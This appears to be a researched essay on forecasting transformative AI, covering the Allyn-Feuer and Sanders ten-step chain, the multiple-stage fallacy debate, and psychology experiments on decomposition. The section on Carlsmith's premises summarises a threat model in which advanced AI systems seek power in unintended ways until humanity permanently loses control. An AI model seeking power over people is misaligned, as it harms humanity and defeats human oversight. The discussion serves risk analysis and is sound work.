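The chain includes a robots step because "nearly all" valuable tasks include manual work. Sanders doubted that robot bodies in 2023 could do most human jobs, even with a human-level AGI controlling them. As evidence, he pointed out that remotely operated robots were rare. He thought plenty of people, who already have general intelligence, would control one for a dollar an hour, so if companies weren't hiring them, the bodies were probably the problem. Christiano objected that how good the robots need to be depends on the AI, since a very capable system could get by with existing hardware. METR's measurements can't settle this because they come from work done on computers.

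If the earlier steps succeed, developers still need enough chips and electricity to run AGIs across the economy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave this 46%, and Sanders said their unconditional figure would have been "much, much lower". If AGI is already cheap to run, investors have a strong reason to build chip factories and power stations.

One reader thought 46% was still too low, because a world with cheap AGI and good robots could build factories extremely fast. Sanders replied that if training the first AGI takes 10^30 operations or more, somebody must build the chips for that training before the AGI can help build anything. He was willing to assume help from earlier systems, such as narrower AI or an expensive human-level system.

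The evidence from 2026 is mixed because computing power for AI was growing far faster than the number of machines that print the chips. If the number of machines grew 20% a year, there would be about 22 times as many by 2043. Any further growth in AI computing would have to come from better machines, better chips, or capacity taken from phones and other products.

### What it means to avoid derailment

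Sanders explained that the derailment figures are the chances that such events do not delay AGI beyond 2043. The 70% for war therefore implies a 30% chance that war causes such a delay, not a 30% chance of war. He and Allyn-Feuer counted only the most severe events and assumed that a good fraction of those would not cause a long enough delay.

Depressions are the simplest example. The paper estimates the risk of a severe one at about 0.5% a year, or roughly 10% over 20 years. If about half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043, the chance of derailment is 5%, which leaves a 95% chance of avoiding it.

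The first five probabilities assume a world without derailments. Sanders clarified this after a reader pointed out that if the first five events had actually happened by 2043, they would probably have happened just before the deadline, leaving hardly any time for a war to interfere. Each of the last five probabilities is the chance of avoiding one kind of disruption in a world otherwise on track. The product of the first five, 1.1%, is therefore the forecast for an undisturbed world, and the risk of derailment reduces it by 62%.

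Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that a world on track for transformative AI would face more danger from regulation, war and engineered pandemics, and less from natural pandemics. They may not have applied this reasoning consistently. Much of their estimate for war concerned a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. But the previous step assumes a massive expansion of chip production, and some of the new factories would presumably be elsewhere. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and said that their figure might be too closely tied to the current distribution of factories.

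He also explained that they gave derailments so much weight because they thought AGI, if it came by 2043, would probably come late in the period, so even a short delay could push it past the deadline. A forecaster who expects AGI by 2032 would have 11 years of slack and should assign much lower probabilities of derailment from the same wars and depressions.

Regulation looks like a real possibility in 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a 5–20% chance to the American-Chinese agreement, which would leave only about three years before the deadline. Weaker rules could also cause delay, particularly in medicine, law and other licensed work, so 30% for all regulation together is not obviously too high.

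### What moves the total

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that readers would struggle to get a total above 10%. The totals below are recalculations, not the authors' forecasts, and each keeps the other steps fixed.

| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| Cost step raised from 16% to between 26% and 36% | 0.6–0.9% |
| Cost step raised to 50% | 1.2% |
| Algorithms and learning both certain | 1.7% |
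| All five derailments ruled out | 1.1% |
| First five steps all certain | 38% |

Even certainty about the cost step would give only 2.5%, so anyone who believes 20% must disagree about several steps at once. A single belief can lead someone to disagree about most of the steps. For example, if AI soon does most AI research, it could find better algorithms, make learning faster, cut running costs and design better robots.

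Sanders thought the speed of this self-improvement was the main source of his disagreement with Christiano. He expected AI to speed up research, but not by orders of magnitude. OpenAI then had about 400 employees, and automating half their work would let them do the work of 800, which he considered helpful but not "path-breaking". Researchers would still have to wait for scarce chips to run their experiments. Even a human-level AGI that cost as much as a person might not change much at first, since AI companies could already hire from millions of clever people and had chosen not to.

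A reader replied that such an AGI would be nothing like another employee. It could work around the clock, which might make it three or four times as productive, and its owner could copy it or start and stop it instantly. Sanders conceded that he was oversimplifying and that copying would matter. But the stronger part of his argument was the shortage of chips, which copying doesn't remove.

Kokotajlo's 2026 estimate that AI had doubled the speed of software engineers is close to Sanders's example of 400 people doing the work of 800. Kokotajlo's estimate and the faster growth of METR's time horizons make it harder to assume gradual progress until the late 2030s, though more computing power may explain much of the acceleration.

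### The authors' defence of their framework

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and named two mistakes that would make their total too low. One would be to ignore parallel paths to AGI, which they argued they had avoided by choosing generic steps that don't assume any particular algorithm. They firmly assumed only that AGI by 2043 would run on semiconductor chips made in expensive factories, and that assumption still seems very safe.

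The other mistake would be to use unconditional probabilities. They replied that they had assumed much faster growth in chip factories and power stations, and much faster improvement in the price and efficiency of chips, than they would otherwise expect. This answers the objection well for chip production but less well for Taiwan, as Sanders partly conceded. Critics also question whether people can avoid such errors at all in a list this long.

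The authors expected "stunning advancements" in AI and gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100, but only 0.4% by 2043. In a later comment, Sanders offhandedly guessed 3% by 2053. That is more than seven times the 2043 figure for only ten more years, so much of the pessimism concerns the deadline. A reader who accepts the authors' general picture but thinks progress since 2023 has put the world a decade ahead of their expectations would estimate the chance by 2043 at nearer 3% than 0.4%.

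### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in 2021. It concerns what he called APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning their models of the world include a reasonably accurate picture of the effects of gaining or losing power over people.

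Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six premises, conditional on the ones before. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
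4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. He warned against taking the number too seriously. With low and high probabilities for the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

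Expecting the technology sooner can't explain that revision by itself. If the first premise were certain and the others stayed the same, the product would be 7.9%. If the second were certain too, it would be 9.9%. To get above 10% by multiplying these premises, Carlsmith must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the last four, which concern how hard AI is to control and what happens if control fails.

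The second premise, which Carlsmith put at 80%, shows that a published conditional probability can still be hard to check. In a later online discussion, one critic described the 80% as the chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI, and mocked it for being so low. Others pointed out that it was the chance of strong incentives to build APS systems, a narrower category. One of them, who also thought the report was importantly wrong, put his own figure at 90% and then at perhaps 95%. He did not go higher because some other design might be more competitive by the time people could build APS systems. Another participant thought even 90% was too low and offered him a bet, with spending of more than $1 billion a year as the test. The participant who had given 90% replied that by "strong incentives" he had meant something much larger, and one comment noted that Carlsmith gave little indication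 of what the phrase covered. Using 95% would raise the original product only from 5.1% to 6.1%, so the argument was mostly about Carlsmith's judgement and hardly affected his conclusion.

Treated as a timeline forecast, the first premise is a single 65% probability with a date. That probability already includes the risks of wars, slumps, chip shortages and missing algorithms, so multiplying it by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's derailment figures would count the same risks twice. The words "financially feasible" make cost part of the premise, but without a threshold like $25 an hour. Adoption comes later in the chain, under incentives and deployment.

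Carlsmith's 65% by 2070 is higher than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 41% by 2100, despite the deadline being 30 years earlier. Part of the gap could be disagreement about AI, but the events are also very different. An APS system needs to beat the best humans only at some powerful tasks, and a developer could build one at great expense in a single data centre, without any robots or more than one customer. Kokotajlo expected AI to match top experts by about early 2029. If he is right, Carlsmith's first premise could come true more than 40 years before its deadline, and before the robots in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's fourth step could do most of the world's manual work.

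## Does multiplying stages give answers that are too low?

Several readers dismissed Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% as an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, gave this name to listing the stages that an outcome requires, putting a probability on each, multiplying them and ending up with a small number. He thought the number would usually be too low, for three reasons:

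- People don't update enough on the earlier stages having succeeded. They may know that P(C|A and B) is the chance of C in a world where A and B have happened, but they picture something much closer to the present world.
- They overlook other routes to the outcome, so some of the stages aren't really necessary.
- They avoid probabilities near 1. Someone who gives 70% to stages that deserve 95% can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough of them.

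Yudkowsky added that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages. He advised against the method altogether. But a forecaster could make any one of these mistakes without the others, and each has a different remedy.

### Nate Silver's six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver's six stages were "free-for-all", "heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "winnowing", "delegate accumulation" and "endgame". He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of surviving each one, and multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

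By late March 2016 Trump had survived the first four stages. Silver's chain implied a 25% chance that he would survive the last two, but prices on prediction markets implied about 75%. Yudkowsky thinks the estimate was too low because Silver had imagined the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have imagined a candidate who had already survived four stages that Silver expected to be hard.

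The comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because his 25% covers every way of getting through four stages, including narrowly, while traders in March could see the delegate count and the latest polls. Still, the gap is very big, and this difference may not explain all of it.

The example is weaker evidence that people overlook other routes. According to Arbital's page, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so the sixth was hardly a separate obstacle. Yudkowsky, writing before the convention, didn't think other routes had mattered much in this case.

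The example better illustrates the reluctance to assign probabilities near 1. To match the markets, a forecaster would have had to assign about 90% to the delegate stage and 80% to the convention stage. Yudkowsky thought those figures would have sounded wildly overconfident without a market to support them.

Silver later agreed that his forecast was too low. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him as writing "We made a big mistake", and he blamed this largely on not having a statistical model. In a passage that MetaFilter's *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) reproduces, he wrote that 2% or 5% was too low but 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. A six-stage chain could have produced such a figure. Chances of 63% for each of the first four stages and 87% for each of the last two give about 12% at the start and about 75% after four successes.

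Silver didn't stick to his 50% figures, either. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) lists his published estimates, which rose to 12–13% by early January. No state had voted by then, so at least four stages remained, and the original chain would have given 6% at most. Silver also noted that the nomination was just one event, which makes it hard to judge any of these numbers.

### When one cause affects several stages

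Failing to update leads to the largest errors when the stages share a cause. Suppose transformative AI requires four stages: fast learning, low running costs, good robots and enough chips. There is a 30% chance that AI speeds up its own research and algorithms improve very quickly, in which case each stage is 90% likely. Otherwise, each stage is 30% likely. These figures are invented, and the stages are independent within each scenario.

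| Step | Chance on its own | Chance if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast learning | 48% | 48% |
| Low running costs | 48% | 64% |
| Good robots | 48% | 78% |
| Enough chips | 48% | 85% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **20%** |

The correct answer is 0.3 × 0.9⁴ + 0.7 × 0.3⁴, or about 20%, which is almost four times the product of the separate probabilities. It is higher because each success is evidence that algorithms are improving quickly. After three successes, the fast scenario is 92% likely, so the forecaster should be optimistic about the fourth step. A forecaster who understood this but adjusted only half as far as necessary would give the four steps probabilities of 48%, 56%, 63% and 67%, which multiply to 11%.

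The 2016 general election is a real example. Suppose Trump had needed three states and had a 20% chance in each. If the polling errors had been independent, he would have won all three 0.8% of the time. If the same error had affected all three equally, he would have won them all 20% of the time. In fact, polls underestimated his support in key states by two to six percentage points, according to Quanta Magazine (2016). The Princeton Election Consortium, an academic forecasting site, had allowed for a shared error of less than one point, while FiveThirtyEight had allowed for about four. Their estimates of Clinton's lead were very similar, so the allowance for shared error was the main difference between their forecasts. The modeller at Princeton admitted that the setting had seemed minor when he chose it in July.

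Shared causes can also make a joint probability lower. Rapid progress in AI might make cheap AGI more likely but also frighten governments into regulating it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed such an effect when they raised their estimates of the risks of regulation and war for a world on track to AGI.

### Did the ten-step forecast update enough?

Sanders agreed that AI progress, running costs and chip production are "massively correlated", but said that the conditional figures already allowed for this correlation. Critics replied that the adjustments were too small.

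One critic pointed out that the paper's 10% risk of a severe depression is just the historical base rate. He argued that a severe depression should be much less likely than usual if AI were already doing a fifth of the work that people did in 2022. He also thought that only about one in ten such crises, not one in two, would delay AGI past 2043, because earlier financial crises had not visibly slowed patents, scientific papers or the growth of AI models.

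The same critic noted that the paper's hypothetical X100 chip was roughly what existing price trends would produce in 20 years anyway. If so, the authors had hardly adjusted their forecast to account for the success of the earlier steps.

Sanders again answered that AGI can't help build the chips needed to train it. This is a good reply for the early years but a weaker one for the last decade, when the systems leading up to AGI should already be doing a lot of research and engineering, as Sanders himself expected.

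Some of these criticisms have little effect on the total. If the chance of avoiding a depression rose from 95% to 99%, the forecast would stay at about 0.4%. The technical steps matter far more. In the invented example, the probabilities rise steadily because each success makes the next step more likely. The paper's technical steps, at 60%, 40%, 16%, 60% and 46%, don't follow this pattern. That is suspicious, but it doesn't prove a mistake, because a later step may be harder.

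Another critic argued that strict regulation would slow progress in algorithms and hardware, so a world where the technical steps succeed is probably one without strict regulation. Sanders clarified that the derailment figures apply to a world otherwise on track for AGI, so regulation or war could come in 2030, long before the technical steps were complete. This answers both that argument and the objection that late derailments have too little time to occur.

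That reply works if the authors apply it consistently. The critic doubted that they did, because they sometimes assumed AGI already existed, as when they considered engineered pandemics. Sanders thought this was reasonable because an early, expensive AGI would probably exist well before a cheap one. The critic still rejected the 70% for war, but he no longer necessarily disagreed with the 70% for regulation.

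### Steps that can make up for each other

Christiano's main objection was that several of the steps are quantities that trade off against each other. He compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normal (bell-curve) variables is above its mean by multiplying the chances that each variable is above its own mean. Each chance is one half, so if the variables are independent, all five are above their means only 1 time in 32, or about 3%. But their sum is above its mean half the time, because a high value of one can make up for a low value of another.

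Suppose running an AGI has to become 10,000 times cheaper, and hardware and software will each independently contribute a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000, with equal chances. A forecaster might require a factor of at least 100 from each. Each requirement is two-thirds likely, so the chance of meeting both is 44%. But a factor of 10 from hardware and 1,000 from software would also be enough, and so would the reverse. Including these two combinations raises the chance to 67%.

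Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities. Christiano answered that "the same objection applies for normal distributions". His five variables are independent, so each conditional probability is exactly 50%, and the product is still 1 in 32. That is the correct chance that all five variables are above their means, but the outcome doesn't require all five to be.

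After reading further, Christiano acknowledged that part of his original criticism was wrong, because the paper's cost step already averages over a wide range of computing requirements, which is the right way to handle a trade-off. But he still couldn't see what the separate probabilities for algorithms, robots and chips referred to, since how much is needed of each depends on the others. Sanders replied that the paper averaged over these possibilities too, and that Christiano simply thought low computing requirements were more likely.

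Christiano's objection seems right for most of the technical steps. It is weaker for the other steps, since better software can't make up for a law that bans the product. The contest's requirement for manual work also limits how much progress on one step can make up for a lack of progress on another.

### Events that speed AI up

The ten-step chain includes five kinds of disruption that could delay AGI and none that could bring it forward. Christiano pointed out that the 70% for war is really the factor by which thinking about war reduces the forecast, not the probability of a separate event. He suggested that a forecaster who includes such factors should also include considerations that shorten timelines. Sanders thought it was easier to estimate the disruptions one by one than to blend them into the other steps, but this doesn't explain why they should all lower the forecast.

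Another critic tried adding some events on the other side, which he called "rerailments":

- an international race to build AGI, like the space race;
- an expensive AGI that is good enough at science to provide the missing breakthroughs;
- an economic boom that leads to a flood of investment in AI.

He gave each of the three events a 5% chance of putting the world back on track for AGI by 2043. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, which raises the total forecast to about the same figure, more than 30 times the original. With a 1% chance for each event, the total would still be about 3%. Sanders called it "very reasonable" to include such scenarios and accepted that doing so gives much higher numbers.

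That is a big concession, but 14% is probably too high if the rest of the paper is right. By the paper's figures, most scenarios that miss the deadline miss it by a lot, and a boom in investment won't make an AGI affordable if it costs 1,000 times too much to run. The critic acknowledged this. His 1% figures are harder to dismiss. When a chain produces an answer as low as 0.4%, a 3% chance that AGI arrives in some way the chain leaves out adds more to the forecast than all ten steps together.

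### Probabilities near 1

A forecaster who never gives a step more than 80% can't get more than 11% from a ten-step chain, whatever the subject. This weakens Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's challenge to readers to get above 10%. If many readers would feel overconfident giving 90% to a step in someone else's list, their low final probabilities are poor evidence for the forecast.

Sanders often defended a step by saying that its success wasn't guaranteed. When a reader called fast learning and extra chip production unnecessary, he replied that he was not "100.0%" confident in either. But the choice between 80% and 98% matters a lot, and pointing out that the future is uncertain doesn't help anyone choose. He also said that uncertainty about the steps produced the low total. Yet a forecast of 0.4% is very confident, and small errors in the same direction at every step could account for much of that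 confidence.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an extreme example. Suppose someone divides the next century into years and estimates the chance that humanity survives superintelligence in each year, given that it has survived so far. Knowing nothing about 2093, the person guesses 99%, and does the same for every other year. Multiplying these guesses gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Dividing the century into decades and guessing 99% for each would have given 10%. Because the answer depends so much on the number of stages, it is little use as an estimate of the danger from AI.

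Harms used the example against a philosophy blogger called Bentham's Bulldog, who had multiplied five stages to get a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. The blogger knew about Yudkowsky's argument and said he had conditioned on the earlier stages. He thought his case was different from Silver's because a candidate who survives three rounds will probably survive the next, whereas building misaligned AI doesn't make it nearly certain that everyone dies. Harms replied that people who say they have conditioned on a stage may not have updated far enough, and that the chain left out other routes to catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human control. Both could be right, since a stage can deserve a middling probability even though people tend to overuse such probabilities.

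The same arithmetic applies to bets that require many conditions to hold, such as the writer Freddie deBoer's wager on AI and the economy. Twenty independent conditions that are each 97% likely have only a 54% chance of all holding.

### The case for multiplying stages

One defender of the method joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The rule is exact, so a wrong answer must come from the inputs. On this view, forecasters go wrong by treating optional stages as necessary or by failing to imagine a world where the earlier stages have happened. Critics should say which stage is wrong and what its probability should be, because naming the fallacy doesn't identify the error.

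Besides Silver, Yudkowsky criticised Jeff Kaufman for his estimate of the chance that cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures after death, would lead to their revival. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). His probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. He had considered physically reviving the body as an alternative to scanning the brain, but gave it a less than 0.1% chance of working. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he wasn't a sceptic looking for extra stages, and before building the model he had chosen a probability above which he would sign up.

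Kaufman admitted one of the mistakes. His first version had so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, and he corrected this in a later version. He also agreed that it is really hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen. Another reader showed how this could affect the estimate. Kaufman had given only about a 3% chance that the preservation itself would go well. If it did, that might be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make research into revival more likely.

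More broadly, Kaufman argued that two examples can't show whether a method usually fails, especially when nobody will know the answer to one of them for decades. He offered a counterexample, the conversion funnel, which companies use to estimate how many people will buy something. If 20% of a shop's visitors put an item in their basket and 25% of those people pay, then 5% of visitors buy. He said such estimates do much better than guessing the final rate directly. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament team, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages "all the time".

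The funnel is good evidence for the arithmetic but doesn't help much with AI. The shop can measure the 25% because it has records of thousands of people who reached the basket, but nobody has observed many worlds with cheap AGI and counted how many went on to build enough robots. The recollection about top forecasters is closer to the AI case, but it is only an anecdote, and most tournament questions resolve within months. Experiments that compare direct estimates with estimates in stages are a fairer test.

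### Why careful forecasters might still be too low

Allyn-Feuer, Sanders, Kaufman and Bentham's Bulldog all knew they needed conditional probabilities. One writer who examined the problem in more detail thinks even careful people underestimate how strongly stages are linked, and that this error matters more than overlooked routes. He gives two explanations.

One reason the answers may be too low is that the same general beliefs lie behind several estimates. Someone who thinks technology always takes longer than its developers expect will give low probabilities to algorithms, robots and chip factories. When this person imagines that the algorithms have arrived on time, they change their mind about the algorithms. They should also doubt the general belief, because it made them expect a delay that didn't happen in the imagined case, but people rarely do.

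The writer looked for signs of this in the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave to its stages. The correlations between stages were mostly positive, so reviewers who gave one stage a high probability tended to do the same for others. He put almost no weight on this result because it comes from a handful of people and shows only that their opinions about the stages are correlated, which doesn't mean the events are.

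The other explanation involves disagreement, as people usually build these chains in response to somebody who expects the outcome. If the first three stages happen against the forecaster's expectations, the other person has predicted better three times in a row, and the forecaster should trust that person's view more on the fourth. But it is hard to adopt a view without understanding the reasoning behind it. The writer compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer. After those losses, the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even without having learned anything new about Boeing.

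This account is plausible and would explain why people who know about the fallacy can still commit it. But how far to update depends on whether the two people really disagreed about the early stages. Sanders expected "stunning" progress in AI, so impressive systems in 2026 are weaker evidence against his forecast than against the forecast of someone who expected stagnation. The writer also conceded that he hadn't seen good evidence that chains produce low answers in practice.

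One reader tried to quantify the argument. He supposed that a skilled forecaster's chances of not underestimating each of six stages are 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50%. Multiplying these gives 8%, so he concluded that any six-stage chain with a tiny answer is at least 90% likely to be a severe underestimate. But his calculation is itself a six-stage chain, and a good total doesn't require avoiding an underestimate at every stage, because a forecaster who underestimates one stage can overestimate another.

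### Making an outcome look likely by listing routes

The opposite mistake is to list many routes to an outcome and give each a probability that looks modest but is too high. If the routes are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add. Ten routes at 8% each give 80%, but if the correct figure for each is 2%, the answer should be 20%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the chance that all of them fail, so ten routes at 8% each give 57%, and ten at 2% each give 18%.

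Reluctance to use extreme probabilities makes a list of necessary stages look too unlikely and a list of alternative routes look too likely. The three "rerailments" at 5% each are open to this criticism, since 5% may just be the smallest number that feels reasonable.

People rarely write out a calculation of this kind. More often, they call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", meaning that any of several routes would be enough, and leave the impression that the outcome must be probable. This gives critics no numbers to dispute, whereas they could at least object to the 16% in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's chain.

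### A checklist for building a chain

1. Write down the outcome's resolution criteria. For each stage, ask whether the outcome could happen without it. If it could, remove the stage or estimate the other routes separately and add them.
2. Combine steps that can make up for each other. Hardware and software, for example, can become a single estimate of what an hour of AI work will cost.
3. Look for causes that affect several stages, such as AI speeding up its own research. Calculate the chain separately with and without each important cause, then average the results, weighting each by how likely that scenario is.
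4. Before estimating a stage, write a sentence or two explaining how the earlier ones came to succeed and in what year. Then ask what else would probably be true in that world, and how much time is left.
5. If the list includes events that could cause delay, include events that could speed things up.
6. Use probabilities like 97% or 99% where they fit. Group small risks together and estimate the chance that any of them prevents the outcome.
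7. Divide the problem differently, with half as many stages or twice as many, and estimate the outcome directly as well. If the answers are far apart, find the stage responsible before publishing any of them.

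## Experiments on splitting a judgement into parts

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on whether people judge better after splitting a problem into parts, which they call decomposition. The results might seem to settle whether a chain of stages is a good way to forecast AI. Unfortunately, writers use the word for at least three different tasks, and most of the experiments don't involve a chain of events at all. The three tasks are:

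- Multiplying factors to estimate a quantity. A café's yearly sales, for example, are its number of customers multiplied by what each one spends in a year.
- Averaging over scenarios to estimate a probability. Suppose rain is 30% likely, and an outdoor concert has a 40% chance of selling out if it rains and an 80% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 80% = 68%.
- Multiplying the conditional probabilities of successive events, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did with their ten steps.

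A consistent error distorts a chain of multiplied probabilities more than an average. If a forecaster's conditional probabilities are all a tenth too low, a correctly weighted average of them is also a tenth too low, but the product of ten of them is 65% too low. Errors also compound when people estimate a quantity by multiplying factors, but they can easily guess one factor too high and another too low, so the errors partly cancel. Overestimates can offset less of the error in a chain, because probabilities can't exceed 100%. A step that is really 95% likely can be overestimated by at most about 5%.

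### Multiplying factors to estimate a quantity

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) tested 151 students at the Wharton business school. About half estimated quantities directly. The rest answered sub-questions, and the researchers combined their answers. For example, to estimate how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, the second group estimated the population, the size of the average family, the percentage of families with a camera, the percentage of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs per owner and the percentage of film that was colour.

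The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true figure by the smaller, so 1 is perfect and 10 means wrong by a factor of ten. Three groups of students each answered three or five questions, which gave 13 comparisons. Splitting the question made the estimates significantly better in nine comparisons and slightly worse in one. It helped most on the hardest questions. For American tobacco production, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones. The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia students had sent in for a radio contest. In one group, splitting it cut the typical error from a factor of 831 to 148, which was still too large for the estimate to be useful.

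The film problem contains something like a short chain, since the share of families with a Polaroid depends on the share with a camera. But these are shares of existing households, so the students could draw on their experience of many households.

Armstrong later found that the method was useful in fewer cases than this study had suggested. For *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people who answered advertisements in a university newspaper. They expected splitting to help only with extreme numbers that people were very unsure about. The table shows the average error factors.

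| Quantity (United States unless stated) | Correct answer | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
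| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large numbers, although only three of those improvements were statistically significant. It worsened the estimates for three of the four small numbers. When MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies, including the one from 1975, they found large gains on all nine extreme and uncertain quantities and no overall effect on the other six.

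They argue that for splitting to help, the parts have to be easier to estimate than the whole, and the errors in them shouldn't all go the same way. If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. In the immigration problem, people disagreed about each part as widely as they disagreed about the answer, so splitting only gave them more chances to be wrong.

Splitting a problem into parts made people a little less overconfident. Those who estimated directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% were. For those who split the problem, the figures were 32.6% and 9.0%.

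Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people for a best guess and a range of possible values for each quantity. Splitting the problem had no significant effect on accuracy or calibration, whether the researchers or the participants chose the parts. However, people who estimated directly tended to guess too low, while those who split the problem tended to guess too high.

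These studies are relevant to one part of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast, the brain's computing power, which they also estimated by multiplying factors. That quantity is certainly extreme and uncertain, but the number of operations per synapse is hardly easier to estimate than the whole. The studies are much less relevant to multiplying probabilities of 60%, 40% and 16%. MacGregor and Armstrong suggested that very small probabilities might also count as extreme, such as the 1-in-100-million chance that an American will die of botulism next year, but they didn't test any.

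### Averaging over scenarios

Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) studied probabilities rather than quantities. In the two experiments of *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by giving probabilities conditional on a related event. The researchers combined the conditional probabilities mathematically. They repeated the questionnaire to test consistency, and measured accuracy with a quadratic scoring rule (the Brier score is one such rule). The combined answers were more consistent and more accurate than the direct ones.

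Kleinmuntz and his colleagues say this happens because combining several answers reduces random error and makes people less likely to end up with an extreme probability. In the concert example, suppose the two conditional estimates have independent random errors of about 10 percentage points each. If the 30% chance of rain is right, the error in their weighted average is about 7.6 points. The average also has to lie between the two estimates, 40% and 80%, so it can't be extreme unless both of them are.

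This is encouraging for forecasters who estimate AI progress separately with and without some major cause, such as AI speeding up its own research, and then average the results. It is not evidence for long chains of stages, where multiplying the probabilities pushes the answer towards zero. Unlike forecasts, general-knowledge questions also have answers that somebody already knows, and a student may have half-remembered a relevant fact.

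Splitting a forecast into more scenarios lets each one be more specific, but the forecaster has to divide the same knowledge among more estimates. Two scenarios require three numbers (two conditional probabilities and the chance of one scenario), while ten require 19. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) analyses this trade-off with mathematical models, not an experiment. It covers forecasts of a quantity, where the forecaster estimates its average value in each scenario and weights the results. Earlier analyses had unrealistically assumed that people would estimate each number equally precisely however many there were. Under more realistic assumptions, splitting may be worthwhile always, never, or only near the best number of scenarios. A forecaster would need to know how their own errors grow with the number of scenarios to tell which case applies.

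### Unpacking effects

People tend to think an event is more likely when someone describes it in more detail, which psychologists call an unpacking effect. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes a 1997 experiment in which people gave a higher probability to death from murder when the question divided it into murder by a stranger and murder by an acquaintance. The usual explanation is that the details remind people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook.

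In 2005, the psychologist David Mandel asked students to forecast terrorism. On average, their probabilities for terrorism by al-Qaeda and terrorism by anyone else added up to 2.4 times their probability for terrorism of any kind. Both kinds could have happened, so the sum could reasonably have been higher than their probability for any kind. But it could not reasonably have been more than twice as high, because terrorism of any kind is at least as likely as either kind alone.

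Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account in *Support Theory* (1994). People judge how much evidence supports each description, then compare the amounts:

Judged probability of A rather than B = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Suppose A has a support of 2 and B has 3, so A gets a probability of 40%. With the same evidence, splitting A in the question into two parts with a combined support of 3 raises A to 50%. Splitting B instead, into parts with a combined support of 5, lowers A to about 29%.

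Professionals make the same mistake. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a made-up case about a detained man who belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it. Half of them used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard method of rating each piece of evidence against every hypothesis. Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% for analysts using the method and 154% for the others. When the researchers asked only whether the man belonged to a friendly or a hostile tribe, the answers added up to about 95% and 98%, respectively.

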